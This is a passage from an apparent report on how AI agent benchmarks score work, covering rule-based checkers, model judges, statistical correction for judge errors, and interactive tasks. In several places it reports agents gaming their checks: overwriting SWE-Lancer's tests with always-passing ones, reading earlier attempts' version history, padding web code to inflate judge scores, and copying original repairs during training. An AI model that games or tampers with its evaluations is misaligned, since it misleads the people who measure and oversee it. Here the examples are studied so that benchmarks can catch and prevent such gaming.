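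Scoring programs in other benchmarks have similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues consider DeepSWE's the strongest they examined, yet in 36 of its 106 usable programming tasks, a reference solution with one block of changes removed still got full marks. They also audited 82 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* and confirmed that the scoring programs for 27 of them accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. In one of these tasks, the agent has to process customer transactions, and the program compares five totals without checking which customer each transaction belongs to, so an agent can get full marks by assigning them all to "unknown customer".

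An agent can also tamper with the check. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. The password stopped the agent from reading the tests but not from overwriting them. According to Zhu and colleagues, an agent could replace each test with one that always succeeds and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

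### Good work that fails

Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task about booking a flight because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic, the model's developer, says the loophole gave the customer a better solution than the one the task's designers had in mind.

Whether the verdict was wrong depends on what the task is supposed to measure. If the agent should do the best it can for the customer within the written policy, it succeeded. But an airline might well agree with the verdict, since it would presumably want the loophole closed. The Checklist advises designers to accept every final state that a successful attempt could reach, which is hard to do for solutions they haven't thought of. The equivalents in *Veritas* wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they differed from the reference solution only in harmless ways and the τ²-bench rule accepted them all.

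An agent can also do a task correctly and fail because the answer key is wrong. Princeton HAL warns on its *τ-bench (airline, original)* page that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their scoring or wording. Some keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others require the agent to cancel a flight against the policy, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26 tasks.

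*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports that 23 of 150 failure verdicts from five benchmarks (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in seven the task was broken. Two language models reviewed all 150 attempts, and people checked every case on which the models disagreed, plus a sample of the rest.

| Benchmark | What the rule checks | Failed attempts reviewed | Good work marked as failed | Broken tasks |
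|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | answer, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | the same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| OSWorld | final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| AssistantBench | answer found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| WorkArena | records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |

WorkArena had no scoring errors in 24 attempts, which fits the idea that rules work best when success means specific values in specific fields. The samples are small, though, and a true error rate of about one in ten could still produce this result. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* can't show how often these rules pass bad work, because the reviewers only looked at failures.

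On CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. The scorer had rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed such problems and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic made these changes together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from fixing the scoring rule.

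Loosening a rule to accept more good work usually lets in more bad work too. A rule that accepts anything within 1% of 96.124991… would pass "96.12", but it would also pass 95.5, which might come from a real mistake. Stating the required number of decimals in the prompt partly avoids this trade-off.

### Memorisation and shortcuts

Even a rule that always scores answers correctly can't show how an agent reached them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, point out that a lookup table of stored answers could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. Static tasks are particularly vulnerable to this because their inputs are the same every time, so a stored answer always works. Agent benchmarks also tend to have only a few hundred tasks, and developers can write what they know about those tasks directly into the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues consider this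 a much more serious problem than a model having seen the tasks in its training data.

The usual protection is to hold out some tasks, keeping them from developers until the final evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues argue that held-out tasks should differ more from the public ones when a benchmark is meant to measure a more general ability. They define four levels of generality, which are unrelated to difficulty levels, and check 33 benchmarks against them.

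| What the benchmark is meant to cover | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks that do so or plan to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | US grade-school maths problems | more problems of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions | booking flights | cases with changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain | using the web | whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
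| Several domains | using the web and controlling robots | whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Their main case is WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and GitLab. When they examined its leaderboard, an agent called STeP led with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written procedures for the specific tasks in the benchmark. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, STeP adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. If Reddit changed its addresses, the procedure would stop working, and a task that relies on dozens of such procedures would fail if any one of them did.

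STeP's developers wanted to build procedures for tasks they knew in advance. The design makes sense for that purpose, and Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse them of cheating. But STeP's score would mislead someone choosing an agent for other websites, and WebArena had no held-out tasks to correct this. Kapoor and colleagues think STeP would have scored far lower on unfamiliar sites. They hold benchmark designers responsible, because preventing shortcuts in one benchmark is easier than inspecting every agent for them.

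Holding out tasks doesn't fix a faulty scoring rule, since an agent that does nothing would pass a held-out refusal task as easily as a public one. It also doesn't stop an agent from finding answers during the evaluation. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Starting each attempt in a fresh environment prevents this.

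### What rules do well

Scoring by rules costs little enough to be used on a very large number of attempts. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times each on the 507 tasks of ThinkingBox-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service and office work, which makes about 122,000 attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65% of its attempts and passed 25% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had the same 65% chance of success, the model would have passed about 0.02% of them all 20 times. So GPT-5.4 solves some tasks reliably and others only now and then, which neither the average nor a single attempt per task could have shown.

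Rules are also repeatable. A program that compares two databases gives the same verdict every time. Tests that run code can vary a little, but when Zhang and colleagues scored the same patches three times on 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks, verdicts changed on only two tasks. This makes errors easier to find and fix. Anyone can run the program on an attempt they know to be wrong, and after a repair the maintainers can score old attempts again, provided they saved the results. (How rules compare with judges in accuracy is a matter for the next section.)

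In reinforcement learning, a rule gives an unambiguous reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and takes little compute per rollout. But the reward can still be wrong. A model trained on the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks would have received the full reward for not responding on 19 of them.

### Leaving only narrow questions to a judge

Some requirements are hard to express as a rule. ThinkingBox, the software behind ThinkingBox-Bench, uses rules for everything the agent does to the records and a model for small questions of meaning. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a hotel guest wants a quiet room, away from the lifts and ice machines. The test runs as follows:

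1. The software starts a fresh session in which the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open.
2. The agent talks to a simulated guest, who gives the booking reference and the exact preference only when asked. It can change records only through the tools it has for the task.
3. A program computes a hash of the final database, a short code that changes if the data change, and compares it with the hash of the target. In the target, the booking contains the request and the ticket is marked as solved.
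4. A model answers one yes-or-no question: does the agent's reply say that the preference is subject to availability?

The agent must pass both checks, so an agent that says it has added the request without doing so fails at step 3. Step 4 needs a model because there are many ways to say that a quiet room isn't guaranteed.

The tests don't usually check the order of the agent's tool calls. An agent can still do the job if it opens the ticket before the booking, skips an unnecessary look at the guest's profile or retries after a temporary error. Microsoft checks for specific actions only when a task requires or forbids them.

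Asking a model a narrow question could also fix τ-bench's refusal tasks. If the model checked whether the agent had told the customer that the ticket was non-refundable, an agent that did nothing would fail. τ²-bench already includes written criteria for a model to assess, but according to Zhang and colleagues, those criteria don't affect the score in any of the tasks they audited.

ThinkingBox compares the whole database with a single target. This catches unwanted changes, but it also rejects any valid solution that leaves different records, so it doesn't solve the problem that Opus 4.5 ran into. The question to the model checks only whether the reply mentions availability, so a curt or confusing reply could still pass.

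## Tasks scored by a judge

In the second version of the meeting errand, a program can check that the invitation to Melissa gives the right time, but not that it is tactful. The agent must therefore also meet a standard of quality that no short program can check.

Some agents also have to train a model on the judge's scores. They need to achieve a real improvement even though this reward is noisy and can be exploited.

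### From criteria to a verdict

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, with 150 tasks that maintainers of open-source projects wrote for their own code. A rubric is used to judge whether the maintainer would merge the agent's patch, meaning accept it into the project.

The maintainer splits this question into criteria and chooses how to check each one. Unit tests check what the code does, and a shell command checks that the project still builds. Another program runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the problem. A language model reads the patch and scores qualities such as readability against a written criterion, which the patch meets if its score reaches a threshold. The maintainer also gives each criterion a weight and decides whether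 it is a blocker, meaning that failing it would stop the merge.

The verdict then follows in two steps:

1. If the patch misses any blocker, it fails and scores zero.
2. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Suppose the blockers carry 60% of the weight and two other criteria carry 25% and 15%. A patch that misses only the 15% criterion scores 85%. A patch that misses one blocker scores zero, even if it meets both of the other criteria.

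In one real task, the agent has to add a LOG_WARNING function to a C++ project and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line would reach the file. The maintainer had made proper use of the function a requirement for passing, so the patch fails. A program could search for this pattern, but to catch other clumsy ways of writing the same thing, the maintainer would have to predict each of them.

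Written criteria can be wrong too, so the author of each task tries to write a bad solution that passes the rubric, then a good one that fails it. These attempts resemble the near-misses and equivalents that Zhang and colleagues used to test rules. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separate them.

Lu and colleagues made FrontierCode's tasks harder by adding quality criteria instead of requiring larger patches. Its patches are smaller than DeepSWE's, yet agents solve fewer of its tasks, which is consistent with the criteria adding a requirement and not just more work. The two benchmarks also use different projects and problems, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria. In June 2026 the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to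 version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge that only reads the record of an attempt can miss anything the record doesn't show. An agent judge has tools, so it can open the finished file, query the database or look up a fact on the web before it decides.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps. It contains 516 attempts at 155 tasks involving web search, files and databases, and office software, each labelled as a success or failure. For every task outside web search, the benchmark replays the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment until the environment reaches the same final state. The judge gets the task and the record, chooses what to inspect, and gives its verdict. For example, if the task was to add a heading to the third slide, the judge can open the presentation and check for the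 heading.

Each judge's score is its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's passes that are real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that the judge passes). Tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. If half of all attempts were successes, a judge that passed everything would score 66.7, which is higher than either model scored without tools.

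Tools help a judge more when the record leaves out more information. With them, GPT-5-mini rose from 45.1 to 76.3 on PowerPoint tasks but only from 65.5 to 67.3 on database tasks. Letting the judge take more turns with its tools also helped. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1. DeepSeek with tools beat that score, but GPT-5-mini with tools did so only at medium effort.

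Shi and colleagues left out office tasks with subjective elements, so their results for office software concern matters of fact. A judge can use tools to check whether a heading exists, but they don't help much in deciding whether the heading is good.

### What unit tests miss

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared unit tests with human review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could merge unchanged.

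Only four of those 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, two had other code quality problems, and one didn't correctly do what the task asked. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that passed, about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough estimates by people who don't maintain the projects. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic scaffold.

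In the second, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats the other 32% as noise in the reviews and divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Averaged over the models, the acceptance rate is 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and 24 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment.

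Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue, so the tests had missed a functional fault. The 24 points therefore overstate the effect of the quality standard alone. METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

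The same study estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes when tests score the code and 8 minutes when maintainers do. These estimates are less stable than the acceptance rates, because most SWE-bench tasks take people a similar amount of time.

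Newer models still show a gap. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reports two solve rates for the same attempts. The basic solve rate counts patches that pass behavioural tests. The "tasteful" solve rate also reflects code quality, which a model judge assesses by criteria such as whether the patch is minimal and fits the existing code. The scores for Claude Opus 5 come from *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026), and the others come from Snorkel AI's later leaderboard.

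| Model | Basic | Tasteful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% |

Ordinary programs can catch some of the faults that unit tests miss, without a judge. They can find formatting faults and type errors, and FrontierCode also uses a program to check the agent's own tests. Benchmark designers could add checks for these faults to the rules. A judge is needed for the remaining questions, such as whether the code is readable or takes a sensible approach.

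### When a program is the better scorer

Judges do worse than programs when success depends on details that a program can read directly. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 desktop tasks and compared both kinds of scorer on 120 completed attempts, using human verdicts as the standard. With the same checklists, the programs agreed with the human verdicts on 113 attempts and the model judge agreed on 95.

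The difference was smaller on single checklist items, at 97.3% against 92.2%. But an attempt succeeds only if it meets every item, so one mistake by the judge can reverse the overall verdict.

The judge used screenshots and the record of the attempt. If an agent typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot would look nearly right, but a program that reads the cells would detect the error. The judge also saw only a small part of a long terminal log at a time.

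This comparison favours programs in two ways. Wei and colleagues had excluded 17 tasks that a program couldn't fully check, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. They had also repaired the programs with help from a model judge. They looked for disagreements between the programs and the model on 450 practice tasks, found 76 tasks where the program was at fault, and fixed 68 of them. The programs agreed with people on 85.2% of the 120 attempts before the repairs and 94.1% after them. The unrepaired programs were therefore only about six points ahead of the model judge, which agreed with people on 79% of attempts.

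*AgencyBench* reports much better agreement for model judges. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, had four experts score 50 tasks by the same rubrics as the judges, and found a kappa of 0.93 between the human and model scores. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.93 can't be compared directly with OpenComputer's figures, which are percentages of raw agreement. If people and the OpenComputer judge each passed about half the attempts, chance agreement would be 50%, and the judge's 79% would give a kappa of about 0.58. The programs' 94% would give about 0.88. Converting to kappa therefore widens the gap between the two judges, and that gap must come from what they were judging.

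AgencyBench's judges had better evidence than OpenComputer's judge. For a task such as building a board game, a script opens the finished game, clicks through it and records the screen. One model reads the code, another watches the recording, and the final score is the average of their scores. The OpenComputer judge had to rely on screenshots that the agent happened to produce while working, which might not have shown the decisive detail.

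A single judging mistake can also change the result more in OpenComputer than in AgencyBench. AgencyBench scores work from 0 to 10, so misjudging one criterion out of ten moves the score by about a point, while in OpenComputer it can turn a pass into a failure. AgencyBench also uses judges for qualities such as layout and the look of a game and leaves tasks with a checkable answer to rules, whereas OpenComputer had its judge score tasks with checkable answers, which suit rules best.

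The two results are compatible, because a model judge can apply a clear rubric much as people do when given the evidence, yet still check a spreadsheet's contents poorly. Fifty tasks is a small sample, and the experts' agreement with the judges doesn't show that the rubrics cover everything that matters.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

Suppose 30% of an agent's work is really good, and the judge passes 90% of good work and 15% of bad work. The observed pass rate is

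$$0.90\times0.30+0.15\times0.70=0.27+0.105=0.375$$

When an agent's true pass rate is 30%, the judge reports 37.5%, and 28% of the work it passes should have failed. This judge overstates true pass rates below 60%, gets 60% right, and understates higher ones. It also shrinks differences between agents by a quarter, so a 20-point gap between true rates of 30% and 50% becomes a 15-point gap between 37.5% and 52.5%.

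*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general equation. Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $p$ the observed one, $q_1$ the share of good work that the judge passes, and $q_0$ the share of bad work that it rejects. Then

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

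$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.375+0.85-1}{0.85+0.90-1}=\frac{0.225}{0.75}=0.30$$

METR's adjustment, dividing by 0.68, is the special case of the formula in which maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the models' true rates are lower than METR's adjusted figures.

Evaluators have to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set, a sample of work that people have also judged. With 50 bad pieces of work in that sample, the estimate of $q_0$ has a standard error of about five percentage points. The corrected rate in the example would be 25% if $q_0$ were 0.80 instead of 0.85, and about 34% if it were 0.90.

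*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction is unstable when a judge barely separates good work from bad, because the denominator is then small. A judge that passes 60% of good work and 45% of bad work has a denominator of 0.15, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by almost seven points.

A single calibration works for many agents only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Suppose the judge in the example passes 25% of another agent's bad work, perhaps because that agent writes more persuasively. If 30% of this agent's work is good, the observed rate is 44.5%, and the old calibration corrects it to 39% instead of 30%.

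The assumption is doubtful for real judges. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected human labels for 931 attempts at phone tasks and tested six judging methods with five models each. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and the kind of error depended on the model. Among attempts that at least four of five methods got wrong, 30 of GPT-5-mini's 48 errors were rejections of good work, while 71 of Qwen's 78 were passes for bad work. Errors can also depend on whose work the model is judging. The Qwen judges' rate of wrongly passing failed attempts was 8.8 points lower for a Qwen agent, after allowing for differences between the agents.

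People disagreed as well. Before they discussed their verdicts, pairs of annotators gave the same one 88.4% of the time.

Using several judges can reduce noise. Ehrenberg reports that Senior SWE-Bench now averages the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which makes the result more consistent when the panel judges the same patch again. Averaging also lowered scores by about 4%. Voting lets evaluators choose how strict to be. Using GPT-5-mini, Wang and colleagues got 90% precision and 93% recall when they passed attempts that at least three of six methods approved. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95% but cut recall to 67%.

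Even a perfect correction for the judge's errors fixes only the average score. An evaluator still can't tell from it which attempts the judge scored wrongly, which matters in training because the model receives a reward for each attempt.

### Training on a judge's scores

Wang and colleagues also trained the same phone agent, UI-TARS-7B, with four different rewards. One came from the rule-based checker built into AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The other three came from different models using the same simple judging method. They kept everything else the same and repeated each training run three times.

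The table gives each scorer's error rates on 205 human-labeled AndroidWorld attempts, calculated from the scorer's published accuracy, precision and recall. The success rates are the highest the trained agents reached.

| Source of the reward | Good work passed | Bad work passed | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 87% | 1% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% | 9% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
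| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 3% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen | 94% | 14% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The rule reward produced the best agent, which scored nine points higher on the easy tasks than the agent trained with the best judge. Part of that lead may come from the test, because the same checker supplied the rule reward and scored the final agents. An agent that learned to exploit the checker's mistakes during training would have gained points from them in the test.

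Wang and colleagues suggest that passing bad work does more harm in training than rejecting good work. The judges GPT-5.2 and Qwen have the same overall accuracy, but GPT-5.2 passes less bad work, and the agent trained with it did better. Wang and colleagues call this result suggestive. The difference between the two agents depends on comparing each run at its best point, and they tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. GPT-5-mini also passes about three times as much bad work as GPT-5.2 and still produced a better agent.

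These judges made errors from the start, but training a model against a judge can also make the judge less accurate, because the model learns what the judge overrates and produces more of it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes this in the training of models that build web pages. The team first built a static judge that reads the page's code, looks at screenshots and scores the page against about 26 checklist items per task. Across 671 tasks, it ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. Many of these errors cancel out in a ranking, which averages over hundreds of tasks, but a reward depends on a single verdict.

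When the team used static judges as the reward, the models learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores without making the pages correspondingly better. The team then built a judge that tries the page out:

1. A model reads the task and information about the page, and lists the clicks, scrolls and key presses that would test it.
2. A program carries out the list in a real browser and records what happens.
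3. A judge model scores the recording and the code against the checklist.

With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and test scores rose higher. The team's explanation is that extra code doesn't raise the reward unless it changes how the page behaves. This is plausible, but the judge still reads the code, so models may still be able to exploit it to some extent. The team also tested only its own models.

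Agents can game rule-based scoring too. The same team trained a model to repair software with unit tests as the reward, and on average over three versions of SWE-bench, 28.6% of its attempts passed with the help of a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original repair. Penalising those shortcuts during training reduced the figure to 0.6%. Tests and judges both need monitoring, but a copied repair can be detected from the agent's commands, whereas padding can be detected only in the work itself.

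### Does a judge make the task harder?

Replacing a rule with a judge and adding a standard of quality are separate changes, although benchmarks often make both at once. OpenComputer's comparison changed only the scorer and kept the same checklist and attempts, so the judge's 25 wrong verdicts made the measurement less certain but did not make the tasks harder.

METR's maintainers applied a higher standard than the tests did, which makes the task harder. After METR allowed for noise in the reviews, 24 of the 35 points in the gap remained, although some of these reflect faults that better tests would have caught. Noise might explain a larger share of the gap in Senior SWE-Bench. If its judge wrongly rejected 32% of good patches, as METR assumes its maintainers did, Claude Opus 5's score would fall from 62% to 42% even if every patch that passed the tests was good. The model's actual tasteful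 score is 35%. Snorkel's judge may have a much lower error rate, but the 27-point drop is still an upper limit on how much difficulty the quality standard adds.

A judge's errors also weaken the test for an added requirement, which works only if an agent without the required ability fails every attempt. If a judge passes 15% of bad work and its errors are independent, an agent that always produces bad work has an 80% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If the judge passes 90% of good work, an agent that always produces good work has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. Evaluators can avoid mistaking this noise for ability by having people check a sample of both the passes and the failures.

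An agent that trains a model on a judge's scores has to handle the judge's errors as part of its task. For example, it has to notice that the scores are rising because the web pages are getting longer, and then change the reward or stop the training. An agent that only has to build one good web page doesn't have to do this, even if the same judge scores the page.

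## Interactive tasks

An interactive task can require four things of an agent that a static task doesn't. The version of the meeting errand in which the agent has to write to Melissa calls for all of them:

- The agent has to obtain information that nobody gave it. Melissa mentions her train only if the agent asks about 9:30.
- It has to keep track of a state that its own actions change. If it puts a provisional 9:30 meeting in Gerald's calendar, it has to remember that the entry is there.
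- It has to recover from errors. When Melissa replies that she can't make 9:30, it has to remove that entry and find another time, not just send a second invitation.
- It has to decide when to ask and when to stop. One question about 9:30 is useful, but ten questions about Melissa's Monday would annoy her.

The information needn't come from a person. In ARC-AGI-3, for instance, the agent learns the rules of a game by playing it. Many interactive tasks require only some of the four, and in most of DeskCraft's interactive tasks the agent has nobody to ask. A low score on interactive tasks therefore doesn't show what the agent lacks.

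### How errors accumulate

In the earlier example, an agent that got 98% of its steps right finished only 36% of its 50-step tasks, because a single wrong step ruined the task. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would finish about 36% of 20-step tasks ($0.95^{20}$). On a static test that scored the same 20 steps separately, it would score about 95%.

An agent that notices its mistakes does better. If it makes each of $n$ steps correctly with probability $p$ and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do any damage, its chance of success is

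$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

If the agent repairs half its errors, its success rate is $0.975^{20}$, or 60%. An agent that got 97.5% of its steps right and repaired no errors would score the same, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent makes few errors or recovers well from them.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in practice one error often leads to the next. An agent might get lost halfway through one in ten attempts at a 20-step task, get the remaining ten steps wrong, and otherwise make no mistakes. It would also get 95% of its steps right, but it would succeed 90% of the time. Accuracy per step therefore doesn't determine success on the whole task, so researchers have to run the whole task to measure it.

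### The same tasks with and without interaction

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated assistant in smart glasses. The assistant sees what a simulated person sees and can only give advice. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays the person and turns the advice into actions such as opening a fridge. The simulator carries out each action and renders the new view. At the end, a program checks whether the objects are in the required states. The benchmark has 120 tasks, 20 in each of six categories.

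To make the static version, the researchers cut a recording of each task just before the assistant had to respond and added one question. In one interactive task, the assistant helps the person find and fetch two bottles of coconut milk. In the static version, the question is where the bottles are, and a model judge compares the reply with a reference answer (one is in the kitchen fridge, the other on a table in the garden).

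| Model | Static | Interactive | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.7% | 41.7% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 30.8% | 27.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 58.3% | 31.7% | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5% | 30.0% | 27.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.2% | 33.3% | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 20.8% | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 20.0% | 30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 28.3% | 10.8 |

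Wang and colleagues report large groups of tasks that models solved in only one form, including some solved only in the interactive form. Such interactive-only successes would be rare if the interactive version kept every requirement of the static one. The category scores give a minimum for each model. Fable 5.1 solved at least 27 tasks only in the static form and at least three only in the interactive form. Chance may explain some of the interactive-only successes, but interaction can also help. For example, several assistants asked the person to turn a package over so that they could read its label, which is impossible with a recording.

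The size of the gap depends on the category. These are averages over the eight models:

| Category | What the assistant does | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | helps with a choice | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| Finding | locates missing objects | 46.9% | 26.3% |
| Accessibility | describes the scene to a blind person | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Planning | schedules several jobs | 48.1% | 18.8% |
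| Guidance | leads the person through a procedure | 43.8% | 12.5% |
| Prevention | warns of a mistake in time | 67.5% | 28.1% |

Decision tasks often depend on a single judgment, and interaction barely lowers their scores. Prevention tasks have the largest gap between static and interactive scores, probably because the static question contains a hint. In one task, the person says the dough will go straight into the oven, although it needs a cross cut in the top first. The static item asks whether the assistant should interrupt, which suggests that an interruption may be needed. In the interactive version, the assistant has to notice the problem and speak up unprompted.

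There are also more ways to fail an interactive task, because an attempt succeeds only if every required object ends up in the right state, while a static item has one question. If we count the share of required states each attempt achieves, the eight models average 43.3%, compared with 54.0% on the static items. By this rough comparison, more than half of the 24-point average gap comes from requiring every state to be right. Some of the gap may also arise because a program, rather than a judge, scores the interactive tasks.

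Longer tasks are harder, as the arithmetic predicts. Within a category, the success rate is about 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest (95% interval, 29 to 58). Wang and colleagues measured length by a reference solution rather than by the agent's steps, because a failing agent may repeat itself until it reaches the limit. They call the result provisional because they reconstructed some of the labels from saved records. They also caution that length may not cause the failures, since longer tasks may involve more objects or stricter safety rules.

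They also looked for the first error that led to each failure, and for every model, 70% to 86% of these were errors of perception or memory. Perception errors, such as misreading a label, would also spoil a static answer, and they account for 69.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first errors. Kimi K3 more often lost track of what had happened (39.2%). When the researchers let three of the assistants keep notes as they worked, success on Prevention and Finding rose by 5 to 15 points, or one to three tasks per category. Two of the three did slightly worse on Planning, so notes seem to help an assistant remember facts, such as an open window, but not revise a plan.

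### Instructions that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) isolated a different part of interaction by keeping the information the same and changing only when the model received it. The study split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks of programming, arithmetic, writing and similar work into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per message.

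If a model answers after receiving only the rate of 20 an hour and the target of 60, its answer will be three hours. It will have to revise that to five hours when it receives the information about melting.

All 15 models did worse when the instruction arrived in pieces, with an average relative drop of 39%. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording didn't cause the drop. The models mostly became less consistent. Over ten runs of the same instruction, scores near the top of the range fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

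Laban and colleagues attribute this to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then sticking to their first attempts. Another of their tests supports this explanation. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it got all the information in one message and 59.1% when it got the information one piece at a time. When the user then repeated everything in a final message, it scored 76.6%, so the earlier conversation seems to have lowered its score by about 14 points.

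These results are now history, but newer models still show the drop. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models:

| Model | Drop when the instruction arrives in pieces (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-4o appears in both studies. Its scores in the 2025 study imply a drop of about 28 points, so the two set-ups aren't interchangeable, and progress can be measured fairly only within one of them. In the 2026 study, GPT-5.6 Luna drops about six points less than GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 has the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop.

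Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies were the cause. They replaced each of those replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but scores rose by 22 points on tasks that require calls to software tools and fell by 13 on programming tasks. A plausible reason is that an earlier reply may contain either a bad guess or a useful draft, and replacing the replies removes both.

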